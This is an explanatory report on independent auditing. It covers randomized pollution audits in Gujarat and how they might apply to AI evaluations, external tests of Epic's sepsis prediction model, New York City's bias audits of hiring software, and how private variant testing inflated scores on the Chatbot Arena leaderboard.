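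In a parallel trial, Duflo and colleagues raised the number of government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year at a random half of a larger sample of plants. These plants received more citations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The estimated effect was about half that of the audit reform, but both estimates are too uncertain to establish that better audits work better than more inspections.

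### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of who pays. Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, because the sample was too small to test each part separately. The researchers also had reason to expect that some parts would do little alone.

| Feature | Ordinary audits | Experimental audits | Why changing it alone might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment | The usual fee was too low to cover the measurements |
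| Payment | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool | Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor |
| Repeat measurements | None | A random 20% of readings | Lenient auditors would still win repeat business |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year | Nobody can reward accuracy without a way to measure it |

Even the payment row contains two changes, since the money came from a different source and the fee nearly doubled. The higher fee alone probably wasn't enough to produce honest reports. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who started taking proper measurements would spend an extra 26,000 rupees per plant, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who had been inventing figures could have earned more by taking the new fee and continuing to invent them. The threat of a backcheck and of losing future work gave auditors a reason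 to report honestly.

Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Because every treatment auditor became eligible at the same time, the researchers had no randomized comparison group for the bonus and cannot rule out another cause.

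Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives officials no say in who audits which plant. Plants pay a fixed cost for their audits, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research centre with which the four economists are affiliated. A company can therefore pay for its own audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee, though the experiment did not test this arrangement.

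### Enron and other industries

Gujarat's audit firms were small and competed on price, whereas Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's largest accounting firms. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after overstating its profits by $1.5 billion. Andersen also sold Enron consulting services. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a widely held view that the consulting fees, and Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client, contributed to the reckless accounting.

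Enron shows that a large audit firm with a reputation to protect can fail badly. But it is a single case with no control group, so it can't show how often auditors fail when their clients pay them, or how much the consulting fees mattered. The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies and limited the other services they could sell to clients. Companies still hire their own auditors, though. Three former heads of the financial regulator had recommended making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress declined to require it.

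Some evidence from the oversight board suggests that inspecting auditors may improve their work even without changing who pays them. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors open to the board's inspections did better work than auditors it was not allowed to inspect, who mostly had foreign clients. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that backchecks caused much of the improvement in Gujarat.

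Raji and colleagues also compared 13 audit systems, including those for nursing homes, organic food and children's toys. Third parties do the audits in ten of them. In six of those, the audited company chooses and pays a private auditor, and in the other four, the regulator chooses a public body as the auditor. None of the ten has an outside body choose a private auditor, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

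All six systems that let the company choose its auditor require accreditation, and two also require rotation. Gujarat's old system had both safeguards, and false reporting was still common. The wider research that Raji and colleagues review also suggests that audits are less reliable when companies choose their auditors. Car owners, for example, tend to abandon emissions-testing stations that fail their vehicles. The evidence on rotation is more mixed. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before, but an auditor who stays longer also learns more about how a company works.

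Raji and colleagues conclude that companies should ideally neither select nor directly pay their auditors. For AI, they favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. They also favour a board that could discipline auditors.

### Backchecks for AI

The Gujarat method would transfer most easily to AI tests that someone else can repeat. If an evaluator reported that a model gave dangerous answers to 2% of 1,000 requests, a second team could rerun a random 200 of them on the same version of the model. If the reported rate were correct, the second team should find about 4 dangerous answers, and chance would be very unlikely to explain a result of 16. A rerun could also catch honest mistakes, such as the misconfigured health test that OpenAI corrected after publishing its results for Astra.

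The second team would need to choose the time of its test and obtain the model that customers use. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their ordinary audits and could have run their pollution controls harder on those days. An AI developer can similarly prepare a special version for an evaluator.

Many of the most serious AI risks cannot be measured the way pollution from a chimney can. Two experts can examine the same model and disagree about whether it would help someone make a new weapon, and a better instrument would not settle the disagreement. In such cases, paying evaluators for accuracy would mean paying them to agree with a second opinion, which might discourage them from reporting a danger that others had missed. Repeat tests could still check the facts behind a judgement, such as how the model answered a particular question.

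AI risks also often lack a legal limit enforced by a penalty. The worst polluters in Gujarat probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. When a developer sets its own threshold and decides what happens when it is crossed, as Anthropic does for chemical and biological weapons, a more honest evaluator may inform the public better without changing the product. Customers or insurers might respond to the findings, but the experiment provides no evidence about that.

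The experiment also did not test what happens when the audited party chooses the questions, as an AI developer can. The audit rules fixed the pollutants and the report format for both groups, so the treatment changed who chose the auditor but not what the auditor had to report. The experiment showed that auditors gave more truthful answers when the plants no longer controlled them. An AI evaluator could be completely truthful and still miss a serious problem because the developer had left it out of the scope.

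### A common fund for assessors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that a fund, rather than the companies, select and pay assessors. Leading developers would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and set standards for assessors, and assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

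The fund would address the conflict of interest that remains when employers in New York hire the auditors of their recruitment software. It would also give evaluators an alternative to donations, which METR relies on to avoid taking payment from AI companies. But Koivula and Tlaie's plan copies only part of the Gujarat package. It calls for a second person to check assessments but doesn't specify anything like random, unannounced repeat tests. The fund would also depend on the industry's willingness to keep paying, whereas Duflo and colleagues recommended a compulsory charge on plants in Gujarat and treating failure to pay as an offence.

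Random assignment would be harder in AI because there are few qualified evaluators, and some specialise in a single risk. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's first year, and the firms that volunteered had more capacity than the plants in the treatment group needed. When auditors need a long time to learn how a client works, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than one year. An AI fund could assign one evaluator to a developer for several years and pay another to repeat a random sample of its tests.

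## A hospital's test of the Epic sepsis model

The pollution auditors in Gujarat all measured the same substances because the rules specified which ones to measure. When researchers at a Michigan hospital tested Epic's widely used sepsis model, they decided for themselves what to count, and much of their disagreement with Epic came from that decision.

Sepsis occurs when the body reacts so severely to an infection that it damages its own organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other conditions. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used software from Epic Systems. The company's Epic Sepsis Model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their electronic record. It produces a score from 0 to 100 roughly every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when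 the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set.

### How to grade a warning

The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The ROC curve plots the share of patients who develop sepsis that the model would flag against the share of other patients it would flag, at every possible threshold. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, it doesn't depend on where a hospital sets its alerts.

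*Sensitivity* is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags. *Alert burden* is the work the alerts create, often expressed as the number of patients staff must check to find one real case. Lowering the alert threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms.

A model that ranks patients well can still burden staff with many false alerts, because most patients don't have sepsis. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 30 develop it. A model that flags 80% of them and 10% of the other patients will raise 24 correct alerts and 97 false ones, so staff will check about five patients for each case they find.

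Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet for hospitals. It had developed the model with data from three health systems, not including Michigan's.

### What the hospital found

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a relevant diagnosis code and the patient showed two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours.

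The AUC was 0.63, well below the range Epic reported. Wong and colleagues also reported how many stays the model flagged and how many sepsis cases it missed at a threshold of 6. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

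The model's sensitivity was therefore 33%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they reassessed patients at every alert to find sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

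An alert is most useful when doctors might otherwise act too late. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. They accounted for one in every 38 hospital stays the model flagged.

### When does a prediction count?

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had developed the model. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing records to identify sepsis, although hospitals bill for it inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

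Singh nonetheless said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently, a simple example of developer framing, and he thought Epic's definition was less useful to hospitals and patients.

Timing matters because the model uses antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score at 2:15 p.m., and at 3 p.m. the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The model is credited with predicting sepsis 45 minutes early, even though the doctor had already acted. Researchers call this *label leakage*, because information about the answer has leaked into the data used to predict it.

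Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this affected the results. They tested the model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, using three different cut-offs for which scores to count. The strictest excluded every score after staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, because any of these orders suggests that someone suspected sepsis.

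| Scores that counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital could therefore look excellent or useless, depending on which scores were counted. The top row includes scores from after the patient had met the sepsis criteria, which are too late to serve as a warning. The middle row is close to what Wong and colleagues had found. The bottom row is closest to what a doctor wants to know, and there the model did no better than chance. The difference between the last two rows affects most sepsis patients, because in 85% of cases staff ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria.

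Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because any model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders as inputs, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that the model relied partly on clinicians' suspicions.

### Epic's defence

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, the company said that doctors already recognise many septic patients and that the model is meant to find the harder cases. By that standard, it argued, the model had succeeded with the 183 patients. It also said the researchers had set the threshold too low and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

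The argument about the 183 patients is fair but limited, and a hospital might accept 38 flagged stays for each one if checking a patient is quick. The complaint about the threshold is weaker. Michigan's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for the hospital's real alerts, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms without changing the AUC, but the model would have missed at least as many cases, and probably more.

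Epic also cited a study at Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina, that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The study by Wong and colleagues can't show whether the model saved lives, because it tested the accuracy of the scores, and a fairly inaccurate alert could still help if it made staff more watchful.

Results from one hospital also do not apply everywhere. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that published AUCs for the original model range from 0.47 to 0.83, so some hospitals have obtained results as good as Epic's.

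### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the published criticism can't have prompted the work. But the changes dealt with several of the problems the criticism had raised. Epic replaced its definition of sepsis with the international Sepsis-3 definition, and hospitals can now train the model on their own patients.

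Two large independent evaluations appeared in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. This time the independent results broadly agreed with Epic's, although the two teams quote slightly different ranges for the company's own tests.

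| Model and place | Epic's AUC | Outside researchers' AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
| Version 2, four health systems | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | 0.84–0.88 | 0.89 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the later studies used a different definition of sepsis and included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Most of those people are easy to tell apart from septic patients, which raises the AUC. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions of the model more fairly by running both on the same patients. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, and the new model's was higher at every site.

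The new model also relies less on treatment that has already begun. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores recorded before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The evidence from Mass General Brigham is more mixed. Ignoring scores after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference under the Sepsis-3 definition, but ignoring those after the first lactate test cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

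False alarms remain common. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at the four health systems had sepsis, compared with 14% to 20% in Epic's own tests. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold that caught 82% of cases would have flagged about a fifth of all visits, and staff would have had to check nearly nine patients to find one with sepsis.

The choice of definition still affects the result. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three official definitions. The AUC was 0.85 with the CDC's definition, 0.94 with one based on the government's rules for judging hospital quality, and 0.89 with the third. A vendor and a critic could each choose a respectable definition and report quite different results.

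An independent study can still adopt some of the developer's choices. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a basic blood count isn't ready, because those scores are unreliable. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed that advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the published AUC of 0.82 for that hospital covers only the other 70%. A hospital that wants to know how many of its septic patients the model would help needs both figures.

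Using Sepsis-3 also doesn't fully answer Singh's original objection. To apply it to electronic records, researchers look for patients who had a culture and antibiotics, so a case that nobody treated doesn't count. The alerts might also prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would make some predictions appear correct. Mass General Brigham avoided this second problem by hiding the scores from its clinicians during the study.

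By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, according to Epic, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. Neither of the 2026 studies tested whether the new model reduces deaths.

### Why the hospital could run the test

Michigan Medicine had already used the model to score each patient as part of its normal work, so researchers only had to extract the data for the later study (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, 2024). The hospital's records showed who had developed sepsis and when treatment began. For this question, data on patient outcomes mattered more than access to the model's internals. The researchers didn't need Epic's permission to choose a definition of sepsis or a cut-off time.

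The researchers needed information from Epic to explain the result. They could tell from the scores and records that the model performed poorly, but not that Epic had trained it on billing codes. Epic says its customers can see the model's full formula, its inputs and details of its training.

Hospitals were also unusually well placed to test the model because they could see whether patients developed sepsis, the outcome it predicted. A company that uses a chatbot to answer customers may keep every conversation and still not know which answers caused harm.

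A contract can take away even this kind of access. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an American law school that was about to license a generative AI product when it found a clause forbidding any "test or review" of the system. Under those terms, the school could have used the product but would have breached the contract by checking whether it worked. The vendor dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations.

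## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software and publish the results. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance* that no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

### What an employer has to do

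The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, classify or make recommendations about candidates, and which substantially assist or replace human judgement. A program that ranks applicants' CVs could be one. As Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* explains, the law applies to hiring and promotion for jobs based at least partly in a New York office, or for remote jobs attached to one. It doesn't apply to software that sets pay, selects people for dismissal or looks for candidates who haven't yet applied.

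Most employers rent this software from a vendor, but the city made employers responsible for the audits because it has no power over software companies based elsewhere. The employer hires the auditor (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024, *Auditing Work*). The auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the city keeps no list of approved auditors, and an employer can still look for a lenient one, which plants in the Gujarat experiment could no longer do.

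The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. It can't keep using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 20/30, or 0.67. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If a tool scores people without selecting them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

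US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help an applicant sue under other discrimination laws.

A low ratio can also occur by chance. Suppose a tool is equally likely to select applicants from every group. It selects 30% of a large comparison group, and a smaller group has only 20 applicants. There is a 24% chance that it will select four or fewer of those 20, which would give the smaller group a ratio of 0.67 or lower. Partly for this reason, the city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, but it often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the published results.

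### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8, so employers do publish some unflattering results. But even an audit that follows the rules may reveal little about how an employer treats its applicants.

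An audit that compares how many people in each group score above the median can miss a disparity, because employers set their own cut-off scores, which may be far from the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. Both groups have an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 15 of them are men, then 15% of men get an interview but only 5% of women do. The impact ratio for women at the employer's cut-off is 0.33, and the audit would not include it.

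In 83% of the audits, the auditors also didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several they didn't know it for most applicants. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants haven't stated their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 27/150, or 18%, and their ratio would be 0.6.

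Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the real audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors who lack enough real data may use "test data" instead, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases, auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will be about equal across groups, however the tool treats real people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report, and they found apparently identical results in reports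 from different companies.

One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, a detail that some readers will never reach.

Cen and Alur (2024) write in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city left auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors typically can't inspect the vendor's software or training data directly, but doing so might not make the impact ratio much more accurate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits that estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The amount of data and computing power affected accuracy more than access to the model's internals did. For hiring software, an auditor would probably gain most from complete records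 of who applied and what happened to them.

### How an employer can decide that no audit is due

Before any of this matters, the employer has to decide that the law covers its tool. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
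- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways

Suppose two employers rent the same CV-ranking program. The first gives the program's score 50% of the weight in each decision, a recruiter's rating 30% and experience 20%. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than either of the other factors. The second gives the score and the recruiter's rating 40% each, and experience 20%. It doesn't need an audit because the score counts for no more than the recruiter's rating.

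These weights may also not reflect practice, because a recruiter who sees a low score before opening an application may be influenced by it far more than the company's policy intends. Outsiders can't check this, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's decision. Gerchick and colleagues report that, according to Groves and colleagues, industry lobbying helped shape the definition.

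### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers had published the required documents. They began with companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, then added leading internship providers and employers from their own earlier search for audits. After removing companies with no likely connection to New York, they drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the companies' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer.

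The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time had published 14 audits and 12 notices.

About 5% of the employers had therefore published an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the others had to publish one. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. They give seven possible explanations for a missing document. The second column of this table shows how the law's requirements apply to each.

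| Why an outsider might find nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
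| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the audit must be easy to find |

The researchers wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of those, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law may do the most good by making employers reconsider whether they need the software.

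They also found signs that employers publish selectively. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in their sample were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

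An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to keep it private. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500), while a federal discrimination case could cost much more. But a missing audit doesn't necessarily mean an employer is hiding a bad result, because many employers may have nothing to disclose.

### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

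State auditors re-examined 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. The department had flagged one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA, an information website. One company could account for several instances, and the auditors had not established that any of them was a breach. Both teams looked at the same companies, so a difference in the sample can't explain the gap. The comparison is similar to a backcheck in Gujarat, except that the second team was checking the regulator.

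The state auditors also tested the complaints system by making 12 calls. According to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city routed only three correctly, and the department had received just two complaints in two years.

Applicants can hardly complain about software if they don't know an employer has used it, so two complaints are weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. A regulator that waits for complaints is also less likely to hear about employers that disclose little. In a newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller explained that the department had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

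The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

### Enforcement in 2026

The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities, and that Levine has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

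Levine can also issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. WilmerHale describes that power mainly in connection with consumer protection, and Wright and colleagues had found that Local Law 144 itself gives the department no power to look for breaches. Enforcement may depend heavily on whether the department can use its general powers in hiring cases.

The department no longer waits for complaints before enforcing a different law, which covers sick leave. In February 2026 it wrote to more than 56,000 employers about sick leave. National Law Review's *NYC Employers* (2026) explains that investigators will compare the use of sick leave in a company's payroll records with the average for its industry. If the rate is unusually low, they will look for other evidence that staff couldn't take leave. For hiring software, the department could begin by asking large employers which tools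 they use and how much weight they give the scores. It could then check whether those employers had posted audits.

New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees, but this doesn't change how the city enforces the audit requirement. Illinois, by contrast, made it a civil rights violation, starting in January 2026, for an employer to use AI in hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

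Even under stricter enforcement, employers in New York could still argue that the law doesn't cover their tools. Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer claims to use the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to submit every audit to the enforcement agency for a public archive. With both changes, an examiner who knew that a company used a scoring tool could check the archive for the tool's audit, and a missing audit would be much stronger evidence of a breach than it is now.

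## How developers' choices shaped a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. An outside organisation ran the site, but some AI developers could test many versions of a model anonymously and publish the score of only one. Similarly, employers in New York can pay for an audit and keep a bad result private.

### From votes to scores

A visitor to the site types a request and gets answers from two models, which the site chooses and labels only A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and then sees the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that voters therefore can't judge a model by its reputation.

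The site rates AI models with the Bradley–Terry model, because a simple win rate would favour those that had faced weak opponents. Bradley–Terry gives each AI model a strength, π, and assumes that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). A model with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of votes. The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that never met if they faced some of the same opponents.

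The leaderboard then converts the models' strengths into scores. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a 400-point gap means odds of about 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring model. With a 100-point gap, that model should win about 64% of votes, and with a 20-point gap, only 53%. Few users would notice a 20-point difference, but it can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard.

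### Private tests before Llama 4

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected a random sample of contests from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their developers. Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had tested 10, and academic laboratories none. Meta had another 16 variants on the site's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43.

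After Meta released Llama 4, the public leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the version that anyone could download. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

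Private testing also gives a developer more data, because the developer can collect the questions visitors ask its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. Past questions are useful because some are asked again. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

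Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data to estimate how much Arena data helps. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from the site, with another AI model as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its contests against a Llama model, and the copy whose training mixture was 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On a test of general knowledge, the two copies scored 66.5% and 65.9%. The Arena data improved the model's answers to Arena's kind of question but not its general knowledge.

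The operators object that ArenaHard involves no human voters, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. This criticism is fair because, although ArenaHard's rankings usually match the leaderboard's closely, the match could weaken for a model trained on this kind of question.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals, and they disclose this in the paper.

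### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose a developer submits 27 variants that are all equally good. Each variant's measured score will differ randomly from its true level because the site has a limited number of votes. The *standard error* is the typical size of that difference. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 27 scores will be about two standard errors above the true level on average.

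If the standard error is 10 points, the developer can expect to publish a score about 20 points too high. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of being overrated by that much, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of 27 will be (1 − 0.977²⁷).

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena, as the site is now called, replied correctly that the difference was within the expected statistical noise, but a developer that can publish only the higher score benefits from that noise.

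The size of the benefit is in dispute. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found much larger gains but reported them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena responded that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

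Arena's figure of an 11-point gain from 50 variants is consistent with the calculation for 27. If all the variants are equally good, the top scorer of 50 should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points. With that standard error, the top scorer of 27 would gain about 10 points. If each variant had only 1,000 votes, the minimum before Arena lists a model, the standard error would be about 1.7 times larger, and the gain from 27 variants would be about 17 points.

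New votes gradually remove the error. If a model's score is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes and the model then receives 3,000 more, the original votes make up a quarter of the total, and the expected error falls to about 5 points. By then, the developer may have already cited the higher score in its launch announcement.

If the variants differ in quality, some of the gain is genuine. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the variant that voters like best may not be the most accurate, and a competitor that submits only one model has no variants to choose from. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained.

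### What Arena changed

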